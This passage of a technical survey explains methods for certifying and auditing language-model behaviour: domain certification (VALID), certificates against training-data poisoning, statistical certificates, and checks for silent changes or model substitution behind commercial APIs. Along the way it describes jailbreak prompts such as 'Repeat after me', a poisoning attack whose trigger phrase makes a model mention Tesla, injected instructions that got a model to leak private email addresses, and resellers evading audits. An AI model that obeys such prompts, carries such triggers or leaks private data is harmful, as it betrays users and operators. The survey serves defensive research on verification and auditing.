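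The Oxford answer, domain certification, is to limit the probability of unwanted replies instead.

### A limit that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a company that wants its chatbot to stay on one subject. In their example, a health adviser refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of odd characters to the request. Let L(y|x) be the probability that a language model L gives the response y to the prompt x. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. They define two guarantees:

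- **Atomic certificate:** for one response y, L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.
- **Domain certificate:** L(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every response y in a forbidden set F.

The forbidden set can leave out some off-topic text. Emde and colleagues would leave out "The sky is blue" repeated three times, because it is harmless and nobody would attack a health-advice model to get it. They would include text about tax fraud, and perhaps love poems, since many users might request poems at the company's expense.

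An ordinary language model has no useful certificate of this kind, because a user can write "Repeat after me", followed by the forbidden response, and the model may well comply. Emde and colleagues therefore build a new system around the model and prove the limit for that system.

### How VALID works

The new system needs a second language model, the guide G, which is usually much smaller and learns only from permitted text. G(y) is the probability that the guide would write y without seeing any prompt. The algorithm, called VALID, has three steps:

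1. It draws a response y from L for the user's prompt x and counts its tokens, N.
2. It returns y if log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold chosen in advance.
3. Otherwise it discards y and draws again. After T failed attempts, it declines to answer.

With k = 1, a response passes if L gives its tokens, on average, at most twice the probability that the guide gives them. The guide gives text on an unfamiliar subject a low probability, so such text usually fails.

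Let M be the complete system. For every prompt x,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

In a single attempt, VALID rejects y if L(y|x) is greater than 2^(kN)G(y), so the attempt can't return it. Otherwise, the attempt returns y with probability L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN)G(y). The same limit therefore holds in both cases, and making T attempts multiplies it by at most T. The limit doesn't depend on the prompt because the guide isn't given the prompt, so it holds for every prompt, including unforeseen ones.

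An attacker can therefore fail by making a response too likely. Emde and colleagues give the example "The cow drinks milk". A prompt that tells the model to repeat this sentence makes L(y|x) large, so VALID rejects it. A vaguer question, such as which animal drinks milk, makes the sentence less likely, so VALID may accept it. The best an attacker can do is raise the probability exactly to the threshold.

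Suppose a response has 20 tokens, with k = 1 and T = 1. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.01, then G(y) = 10⁻⁴⁰ and the limit is 2²⁰ × 10⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴. If the guide gives each token a probability of 0.5, the limit is 2²⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 1, which is no restriction. The table adds two values in between and a looser threshold.

| Guide's probability per token | Limit with k = 1 | Limit with k = 3 |
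|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻³⁴ | 1 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | none |
| 0.5 | none | none |

The threshold grows with N because the ratio between the two models' probabilities also grows with N. Suppose L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to tokens of permitted text and 0.01 to tokens of forbidden text. The ratio is then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for a permitted text of ten tokens and 10³ = 1,000 for a forbidden text of three, so a fixed threshold that accepted the first would also accept the second. The ratios per token are 2 and 10, with base-2 logarithms of 1 and about 3.3, so any k between those two values separates the texts.

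### Shakespeare, computer science and medicine

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects.

| Permitted text | Main model | Size of guide | Forbidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 34 million | Film reviews, sentence pairs from a reasoning test, an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 109 million | News on other subjects and the texts above |
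| Answers to medical questions | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 184 million | Answers to questions on other subjects |

With k set so that VALID refused 10% of the permitted texts, 95% of the forbidden texts for each subject had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any particular long text is improbable. The Shakespeare and news tests used 128-token responses. Even if a model gave each token a probability of 0.5, the whole response would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

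The paper also reports a fairer measure, which is the probability that L generates a forbidden text from an ordinary prompt, divided by the certified limit. For medicine, this ratio was above 10⁶ for 99% of the forbidden answers, and its median was about 10²⁴.

With a single attempt, however, the ratio is above 1 exactly when VALID rejects the answer to that prompt, so it also shows how well VALID detects forbidden text. The results depend on where the answers come from. The figures above are for answers from a dataset. When Llama generated the off-topic answers and VALID again refused 10% of permitted ones, the tenth percentile of the ratio was 10⁻⁸, so at least a tenth of the off-topic answers passed. When VALID refused 20% of permitted answers, the tenth percentile rose to 10³, so fewer than a tenth passed.

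A threshold that separates permitted from forbidden text well may still give weak certificates. On the medical dataset, k = 5.35 worked best, rejecting 99% of the forbidden answers and only 1% of the permitted ones. But at that threshold, the certificate restricts a response only if the guide gives its tokens an average probability below 1/2^5.35, or about 2.4%.

For a domain certificate, Emde and colleagues lowered k until even the worst forbidden answer in their dataset met a chosen limit ε. With ε = 10⁻⁵, VALID rejected about 15% of the permitted medical answers. They then tested the system on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. An answer counted only if both Llama chose correctly among "yes", "no" and "maybe" and VALID accepted the benchmark's own written answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% with ε = 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the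 strictest setting, which lost about a third of the correct answers.

The guide was trained on PubMedQA's training questions, so this was a favourable test. On medical and biological exam questions from the MMLU collection, the score was 37.1% with ε = 1 and 14.1% with ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Setting ε = 1 guarantees nothing, because no probability exceeds 1. Llama could clearly answer more of the questions, since it scored 65% with a looser threshold. The guide often assigned a low probability to the wording of exam answers, so VALID refused them even though they were about medicine. Emde and colleagues expect that training the guide on such questions would help.

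Allowing more attempts reduces refusals. With k above 2, allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the share of permitted answers that were refused, and it loosens the limit only by a factor of five. This works only if L's answers vary, because a model set to always choose the most likely token would produce the same rejected answer again.

A company could avoid refusals altogether by answering questions with a small model trained on permitted text, but the answers would be worse. On an artificial number-sorting task, such a model produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

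### Many forbidden answers, one at a time

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately. Emde and colleagues describe a service that handles ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year, and can tolerate producing one forbidden response a year. They recommend ε ≈ 10⁻⁹, which is low enough if only one response is forbidden. If a million different responses are forbidden, each with a limit of 10⁻⁹, the total probability of producing one can be as high as 10⁻³ per request, or about 315,000 forbidden responses a year.

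A million is a small number here, because a single piece of tax advice with 20 places where either of two words would do has 2²⁰ versions, slightly more than a million. The actual total may be far below the limit, but the certificate doesn't prove this.

We could limit the total directly by adding up the limits for all forbidden responses of 20 tokens. This gives 2^(20k) · T times the probability that the guide writes any of them. With k = 1 and one attempt (T = 1), the total stays below 10⁻³ if the guide's probability is below about 10⁻⁹. With k = 5.35, the guide's probability must be below about 10⁻³⁵. Emde and colleagues consider the sum intractable because the forbidden set is too large and too hard to describe.

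They use a finite dataset in its place, so what they establish is the worst limit among the forbidden texts they collected. Another forbidden text could have a higher limit. Their choice of texts also matters:

- For computer science news, they report the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum, because the most probable texts were meaningless repetitions such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" over and over.
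- For medicine, they removed answers that could also belong to a medical conversation, such as "10 million people every year", and concentrated on answers of at least ten tokens.

These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but a company would have to decide how to handle short answers. Anyone with the guide can still compute an atomic certificate for a particular response missing from the dataset.

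The guide ignores the prompt, so it also can't detect whether a response answers the question. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax adviser gives "Once a year" as a good answer to a question about tax returns. The guide would also accept that answer if the user had asked how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, which would give the guide more information.

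The guide also cannot reliably distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. If a medical chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in the language of a medical journal, VALID might well accept it. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the method can probably stop a model from discussing other subjects but cannot by itself make the model behave well.

### When someone alters the training data

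VALID's limits are small only if the guide assigns forbidden text a low probability. If someone slipped such text into the guide's training data, the formula would still be correct, but the limits could become too large to be useful. Such attacks threaten language models in general, and a different kind of certificate addresses them.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, assume that an attacker can change a limited number of training examples in any way. Both work at Imperial College London, and Wicker is an earlier co-author of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska. They define two properties of the response to a given prompt:

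- **Stability:** no permitted change to the training data alters any token of the response, up to a stated length.
- **Validity:** no permitted change makes the model produce a specified harmful text.

Stability suits a laboratory procedure, where changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 could matter. It is too strict for advice on cleaning a kitchen counter, because it counts a harmless change to the first word as a failure. Validity would rule out only a specified bad answer, such as one that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia.

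To certify either property, Ghitu and Wicker divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, and fine-tune one copy of the model on each. The copies then vote on every token. This resembles the vote in randomised smoothing, except that the votes come from models trained on different data instead of from altered prompts. Each changed example affects only one shard, so it can change at most one vote.

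Suppose 60 copies vote for one token and 30 for another. Moving a vote from the leader to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so the result is safe against k changes if the lead is at least 2k + 1. Here the lead is 30, so the token is stable against 14 changed examples. After 14 changes the vote is 46 to 44, and after 15 it is tied.

Making a particular harmful token win can be harder. If no copy votes for it at first, the attacker has to move 30 votes from the leader to that token just to create a three-way tie at 30. So the vote is valid against 29 changes but stable against only 14.

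The published formula for validity appears to be wrong when the harmful token already has some votes. If the leader has 60 votes, the runner-up 30 and the harmful token 10, moving 25 votes from the leader to the harmful token ties them at 35. The formula should give 25, the number of votes moved, but it gives 35, the harmful token's final total.

A longer text is guaranteed against only as many changes as its least stable token. If the first token is stable against 14 changes and the second against 9, the two together are stable against 9. This holds even though each token depends on the earlier ones, because with 9 or fewer changes the first token stays the same, and the copies therefore vote on the second token given the same first token as before.

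### Tool calls and eight stable tokens

In their largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker certified an assistant's choice among 150 software tools, counting any other valid tool call as harmful. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2, a model with 1 billion parameters.

The median guarantee covered 249 changed examples, or 0.5% of the data. The maximum with 500 votes is about 250, so in a typical case the copies must have been almost unanimous. This suggests that the mistake in the formula made little difference here.

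The copies can all agree on a wrong tool, and the guarantee then applies to that wrong choice. The assistant picked the correct tool in 67% of cases, up from 40% before fine-tuning, so the vote selected a wrong tool in about a third of cases.

The main drawback is the computation needed when the system is in use. One copy took 0.3 seconds to answer, while 500 copies took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor. Running them all in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

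Free text was much harder to certify than tool calls. Ghitu and Wicker took a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, divided it into 20 shards, and trained three models on it. The table shows the average number of tokens at the start of a reply that they could certify as stable with their best method, which adds a run-off between the leading tokens.

| Model | 1 changed example | 5 changed examples | 9 changed examples |
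|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 8.09 | 3.65 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 8.31 | 3.18 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 7.96 | 4.52 | 1.30 |

The result that about eight tokens stay stable, roughly the first half of a sentence, therefore applies to an attacker who changes a single example.

Guarantees of validity covered longer stretches of text, averaging 20 to 25 harmless tokens against one changed example and 8 to 9 against nine. Each certificate concerns one particular harmful reply from the dataset, so a paraphrase needs its own certificate, as with VALID.

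Ghitu and Wicker also let the copies vote on phrases of five tokens, which reduces the computation needed to certify validity. Later phrases were often more stable than earlier ones, apparently because the copies gave stock refusals such as "I am sorry, I can't help you with that information", and a model that gave the same refusal to every request would be perfectly stable.

In tests, the vote also helped against attacks far larger than the certificates cover. When an attacker altered 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase made the model mention Tesla, the attack worked 48.9% of the time on a single OLMo model and 5.7% of the time on the vote. The certificates cover only the fine-tuning data, so they don't protect against a malicious prompt.

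### What a random sample of prompts can show

Both methods require control over how the system is built. A statistical certificate only requires running it. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for writing such tests. The program describes a distribution of prompts, often by choosing random items from a network of related questions or facts. Certification then works as follows:

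1. The program draws a prompt at random and sends it to the model.
2. A judge, which may be a simple text search or another language model, marks the response as acceptable or not.
3. After *n* independent repetitions, a statistical formula turns the number of failures into a range for the true failure rate.

Suppose we draw 300 prompts and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Lumos can use, gives an upper bound of 1.2% because it allows for error in both directions.

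The 300 prompts must be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions would provide much less evidence. The result also applies only to the distribution that produced the prompts. If one prompt in a million makes the model misbehave, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it, but a user who knows that prompt can send it every time. VALID's limit would still hold for such a user.

The tested model's weights, its method of choosing tokens, its standing instructions and the distribution of prompts must also be the same in use as during certification. *Lumos* requires a judge that behaves identically in every run and keeps no memory of earlier ones. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) states similar conditions for certifying the judge itself.

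### Driving in the rain

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that take images as well as text. A driving simulator produced 200 random scenes for each test. The table shows 95% ranges for the probability of a correct answer.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
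| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Does the vehicle need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The drop in Qwen2-VL's result for right turns in the rain is real, but the paper's description of it as a critical safety failure is doubtful. The correct answer to this question was always "yes", and in the failure shown, the model advises against turning because of poor visibility. That is wrong in the simulator but hardly reckless. Llava's result for stopping in clear weather is more worrying, because in one scene with a barrier in front of the car, the model answered that the road was clear.

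The range is a statistically sound estimate of how often the answers matched the expected ones. Whether a mismatch is dangerous depends on the question and the judge. A judge can also miss failures. If it detects only half of them, 300 responses with no reported failures put the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 2% instead of 1%.

In another test, Chaudhary and colleagues added random instructions intended to break a model's safeguards to prompts that asked for private email addresses. Sampling one response per prompt, they found that Qwen 3, with 4 billion parameters, protected the address with a probability between 94% and 99%. They then used Beaver, a tool that computes bounds on the probability of a leak over all the responses a model could give to a prompt. The bounds put the probability of protecting the address between 52% and 76% on average, so the model had an average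 chance of at least 24% of revealing it. They attribute the difference to the default settings for choosing tokens, which were used to generate the single responses.

### Very rare failures

Sampling becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, we would need to test about 3 billion prompts without a failure. The same problem arises when we sample random responses to a single prompt. If none of the sampled responses is harmful, the range of plausible rates starts at zero, so we can't tell whether harmful responses are rare or impossible.

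*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), which is partly Oxford work, gives a better lower limit on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a fixed prompt. The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability that a response begins that way. The paper assumes that a response with a harmful beginning stays harmful however it continues, so each harmful beginning the search finds adds its full probability to the lower limit. This limit is certain, with no confidence level attached, even if the search misses most of the tree.

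To find harmful branches quickly, the researchers compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless responses and explore the branches that look most like the harmful ones. In one test, they asked the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. With a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful response and put the probability of one between 0 and 9.2%. With the same budget, the search proved that the probability was at least 4 × 10⁻⁸ when the model chose among the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

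A positive lower limit can prove that a model sometimes fails, but not that it is safe. Proving safety requires the upper limit, which still comes from sampling and was about 2 million times as high as the lower limit. The test also counted any response that named one of three software packages as harmful, including one that warned the user that such hacking was illegal.

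## What can be checked when a model is offered only as a service?

Most of the proofs described so far start from a network's weights, which users of a commercial chatbot never receive. In *Language-Models-as-a-Service*, La Malfa and colleagues group the resulting problems into accessibility, replicability, reliability and trustworthiness. The final version, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in August 2024, uses "reproducibility" instead of "replicability". Their main concern is that the most powerful language models, which also carry the greatest risks, are the hardest to analyse.

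### What outsiders can reach

Price and licensing both limit access to a model. Most services charge by the token, and they split some languages into many more tokens than English, so using or testing a model in those languages can cost up to 15 times as much. Most services also have commercial licences that forbid copying or changing the model.

Without the weights, an outsider can't propagate intervals or linear bounds through the layers, and so can't compute certified radii or optimal robust explanations. Anchors, randomised smoothing and statistical certificates are still possible, because they only require running the model.

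VALID, the method that limits the probability of forbidden responses, needs the probability that the main model gave to each response. An outsider could run VALID around a service that reports these probabilities, provided that they are accurate and describe the distribution from which the service draws its tokens. OpenRouter is a gateway to more than 500 models, and each model offered by a given provider is a separate endpoint. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints they could reach reported probabilities for the most likely tokens. The same reports could fill in the table behind a weighted automaton, but the table would be far too large.

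La Malfa and colleagues suggest that services should return output scores and internal states along with the text, as a compromise between secrecy and openness. But the information that would let an outsider build a certificate can also help a competitor copy part of the model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of such services, describes how researchers used reported probabilities to recover one layer of OpenAI's models for less than $20. Providers then restricted the features that had made this possible.

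It is less clear whether rivals can copy a whole model by training another one on its responses. La Malfa and colleagues treat the question as unsettled, and Zhou and colleagues cite work in which the imitating models mostly copied style and rarely gained knowledge or ability.

### Versions that change or disappear

On 11 May 2023, OpenAI removed a version of GPT-3.5 from its list of available models. After that, nobody could repeat an experiment that had used this version a few weeks earlier. A provider can also replace the model behind a web page without changing its name. Researchers can keep a copy of a model if it is downloadable.

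A certificate applies to one particular network, so a change to the weights voids it. Even a small change can be enough to make it false. The small classifier from the section on safe radii had margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4, and linear relaxation certified a radius of 1/6 around the word at (0.6, 0.4). If an update changes the constant from 0.4 to 0.5, the original word keeps its label, but the margin reaches zero at (0.6, 0.25), only 0.15 away. The old certificate is then false for the new classifier, and a test on the original word would not reveal it.

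A statistical certificate can stop holding even if the weights stay the same, because it also assumes the same standing instructions and software. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several such changes from 2025. Rogue employees or a bad update altered the standing instructions for users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, three times. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

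La Malfa and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Companies could keep old versions available to researchers for as long as possible and give clear warning before they withdraw one.
- They could publish a hash of the model's parameters, which is a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, and a log of every change. Researchers could then match each result to a version.
- They could let researchers register tests that the company runs again at every update.
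- Until then, researchers can run regression tests, which means repeating the same measurements regularly and looking for changes. La Malfa and colleagues consider this the most workable option at present, but an expensive one.

They acknowledge that the first proposal has a drawback. New versions often fix security flaws, so keeping an old version online lets people continue to exploit those flaws. Giving access only to vetted researchers would reduce this risk, but fewer people could audit the model.

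### Different answers at temperature zero

La Malfa and colleagues point out that comparing a model's stored answers to fixed prompts with its later answers can't reliably show whether the model has changed. Two different models may give the same answers, and one model may give different answers to the same prompt.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A model computes a score z for every token, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how the software turns the scores into probabilities:

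P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the first has a logit 1 higher than the second. The software picks the first token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99.995% at 0.1. At a temperature of zero it should always pick the first token, so the same prompt should always produce the same response. Yet users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reported different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero.

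The scores themselves fluctuate, as Chauvin and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper. A service processes many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different graphics processors. Rounding alone causes small differences, because the result depends on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000 each time, but adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one scores highest, and the rest of the output then builds on a different token.

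A provider can make results repeatable by processing each request alone, with software that always performs the operations in the same order. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, does this when it scores responses on its own hardware, and repeated runs give bit-for-bit identical results. A provider that did this for every customer would lose the savings from batching. La Malfa and colleagues ask only that companies offer a deterministic option for scientific evaluation. They mention a concern that this option would make a model easier to imitate.

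A statistical certificate already treats each response as a random draw, so random variation alone does not invalidate it. But the certificate could fail if, for example, responses depend on how busy the service is and an auditor tests at night.

### Detecting a change from outside

Near-ties are also useful for detecting changes. Suppose two tokens have the same score, and an update raises one of them by 0.01. At T = 1, its probability rises from 50% to 50.2%, which would take a huge number of samples to detect. At T = 0.01, it rises from 50% to 73%. If one token had led by 1 instead, the software would have picked it almost every time at T = 0.01, both before and after the update, so the change would have been hidden. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become impossible to detect on ordinary prompts and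 extremely easy to detect on almost any prompt with a tie.

One method sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose first output token varies. Later it sends these prompts again and compares the results with the earlier ones. Finding enough such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints. It cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that see only the returned text.

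Detection is cheaper still when a service reports probabilities. The 2025 method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average reported probabilities with earlier ones. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method based on longer responses. In tests on deliberately altered models, the 2025 method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the earlier method.

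Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints in this way for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. If every such change voids a certificate, certificates for these endpoints would last about 5 to 15 months on average. Some of the changes may have been harmless, because the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

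### Which model is answering?

A provider may also use more than one model at the same time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes the responses of such a service as a mixture:

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

Here P is the distribution of responses from the advertised model, R is the distribution from a cheaper model, and ε is the share of requests that the cheaper model answers. The provider has replaced the advertised model completely if ε is 1, and has diluted it if ε is between 0 and 1.

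Dilution can undermine a statistical certificate. Suppose an auditor has seen no failures in 300 prompts and put the failure rate below 1%, as in the earlier example. The provider then starts sending 10% of requests to a model that fails 20% of the time. Even if the advertised model never fails, the service now fails 2% of the time. If the provider had already been using this mixture during the test, the certificate would be valid for the service but not for the advertised model.

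Zhou and colleagues cite an audit from mid-2024 in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave responses that differed in distribution from those of the original weights. But honest providers also choose different temperatures, standing instructions and penalties for repeated words, so a difference doesn't prove that a provider has substituted another model.

*API-TAIL* tries to separate the two causes. The auditor needs the advertised model's weights, so the method works only for models that anyone can download. It proceeds as follows:

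1. For each response, it computes how improbable the tokens are under the advertised model, compared with what that model would normally produce. It expresses the result, z, in standard deviations.
2. It finds the temperature at which the values of z for all responses add up to roughly zero. This corrects for settings that shift every response in a similar way.
3. It counts the responses with z above 3. In a normal distribution, only about one value in 740 is that high, whereas responses from another model exceed 3 more often.
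4. It raises an alarm if the count is above a threshold, which comes from running the advertised model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 endpoints that appeared honest. The table shows how often it detected various substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B in simulated audits of 200 requests with ordinary settings.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
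|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same model, so detection depends heavily on how a provider runs the substitute. In the last case, doubling the number of requests to 400 left the detection rate for 10% substitution at zero.

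When a model's weights are secret, an auditor can compare a reseller's service with the developer's official interface. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model keeps giving the same answer to such a question, even if the answer is wrong, while other models often answer differently. Easy questions are less useful because most models answer them alike, as are very obscure ones, because a single model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In tests of four models, each repeated its own stored answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models matched them 44% to 79% of the time.

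Suppose the official model deviates from its stored answers on 10 of 100 questions. To allow for sampling error, the test assumes that the official model's true deviation rate could be as high as about 19%. At that rate, the chance of 30 or more deviations in 100 questions is below 1%, so the test raises an alarm if a reseller's model deviates on 30. The chance of 25 or more is about 9%, which is above the test's 5% limit, so 25 deviations don't raise an alarm.

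The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was cheaper or in the same price range. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and found that seven didn't match the official model. Most of these seven were for expensive proprietary models. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents.

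The test compares a service with the official interface, so it can't detect whether the developer itself has changed or diluted the model. A reseller that recognises the test questions could also send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Fang and colleagues make this harder by using ordinary-looking questions that an auditor can easily replace.

None of these tests can certify that the advertised model is answering. They limit the chance of accusing an honest provider, but a test may raise no alarm only because it is too weak, as with the previous release of Qwen.

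### Test questions in the training data

The third issue, reliability, is whether test results reflect what a model can do. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which often includes published test questions and their answers. La Malfa and colleagues call this *dataset contamination*. They mention a paper, later withdrawn, which suggested that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did extremely well on Massachusetts Institute of Technology exams. A later analysis concluded that contamination may have inflated the results.

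Services also carry a risk of *user contamination*. Many companies reserve the right to train on what users type, so a new test may enter the training data because someone used it to test the model. Some companies let customers opt out, but three of the services that La Malfa and colleagues examined offered no opt-out when the journal version appeared.

This also affects statistical certificates. Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts of a certain kind, and an auditor finds about 15 failures among 300. The company trains the next version on those prompts with corrected answers. If the auditor reuses the 300 prompts, there may be no failures, and the usual calculation would put the failure rate below 1%, even though it could still be 5% on other prompts of the same kind. The calculation is valid only if the auditor draws new prompts after the company has finished training.

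La Malfa and colleagues propose a registry of models and test sets. Researchers could look up whether a test item was in a model's training data without seeing the rest of the data, and developers could use it to keep test items out of future training. The registry would also need to detect close variants of test items, since a reworded question can reveal the same answer. Outsiders would have to trust that companies had registered all their data. La Malfa and colleagues doubt that anyone can solve test-set contamination without the developers' active cooperation.

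### Programs as fresh test questions

Testers can also generate new questions automatically. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, asked models to work out the result of short programs without running them. One program starts with a0 = −1, a1 = 0 and a2 = −6, then carries out five steps, such as "add a2 to a1" and "set a0 to a2", that leave a0 equal to 6. Running the program gives the correct answer, so nobody has to label the questions.

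If each line adds, subtracts or copies one of five variables, there are 75 possible lines and about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ ten-line programs. An auditor could draw new programs for every test, and training on old ones would not reveal the new answers. A follow-up paper, *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025), gives cost as the reason for generating programs, presenting them as a cheaper complement to problems that people write by hand. The researchers paired programs with equivalent stories, for example about people who exchange goods, and found that models' scores on the two versions were usually correlated. The match was weaker for sorting, where GPT-4 and GPT-4o unexpectedly did better on the code than on the stories as the problems became harder.

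The follow-up also contains a clear case of contamination. When given the beginnings of questions from a test that had been public for two years, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct continued them almost word for word, including the answers.

A test with new inputs may still use a familiar task. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were accurate on well-known algorithms, such as one for the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. Their accuracy fell sharply on variants of the same length and difficulty, such as one for the similar Padovan numbers. The models seem to have recognised the familiar program and partly ignored the change. When La Malfa and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to simulate sorting programs on lists of 40 numbers, it often gave the correct sorted list but wrote much less than it had for shorter lists. It had probably sorted the numbers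 without following the program, so a score on that test would measure sorting rather than code simulation.

These models are old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The method is still useful for a statistical certificate, because an auditor can state exactly how the programs are sampled and can always sample more.

### Asking a model to explain itself

Outsiders who can't compute a guaranteed explanation can still ask the model to explain its answer. The fourth heading, trustworthiness, concerns how far they can rely on that explanation. La Malfa and colleagues compare GPT-4's explanation of its answer in a sentiment task with a decision tree, a simple classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. If the tree wrongly labels a text positive because it contains the phrase "really good", we can trace the error to the question about that phrase. GPT-4's explanation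 reads well, but the model produces it like any other response, by generating likely tokens from the text so far, rather than by tracing how it reached its answer.

They want explanations to be *faithful*, which for them includes naming causes sufficient for the output, and *stable*, meaning that small changes to the input leave the explanation the same. An optimal robust explanation is provably sufficient, but they concede that such certificates don't scale beyond small models. They recommend approximate methods and probabilistic guarantees instead.

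The 2023 version by La Malfa and colleagues also included a formal condition that the explanation E and the prompt x together entail the output y, given a set of axioms. The journal version omits this condition. The condition may be too easy to meet. If the axioms completely describe a deterministic model, the prompt alone entails the output, so even a false explanation would pass. The definition of a robust explanation avoids this problem because it fixes only the words in the explanation and lets the others vary.

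A user can test a model's explanation in a similar way. Suppose the model labels a review positive, and its explanation is that the review contains the words "not" and "dreadful". The user can keep these two words, replace the others at random in 300 ways, and request a label each time. If the label never changes, the user can say with 95% confidence that the two words are sufficient for that label in at least 99% of such replacements. Anchors are based on the same idea. This test would not show that the model used those words in the original decision, since other words may have been sufficient too.

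### Evaluators with inside access

La Malfa and colleagues recommend that companies at least show their source code, or a very detailed description of the model, to auditors and red teams who agree not to share it. Red teams attack a system to find its weaknesses. Source code alone would not be enough for bound propagation, which also needs the weights.

An auditor who received the weights could try to prove a certificate for the model. Everyone else would have to trust the auditor, because nobody can check such a proof without the weights. Customers would also need some assurance that the service runs the same network the auditor examined.

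### Proving which model gave a response

Cryptography could in principle let a provider prove something about a model without revealing it. Zhou and colleagues define *service integrity* as two requirements. The customer must pay the published price for the tokens actually used, and for every prompt x the service S must behave almost like the agreed model M:

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε

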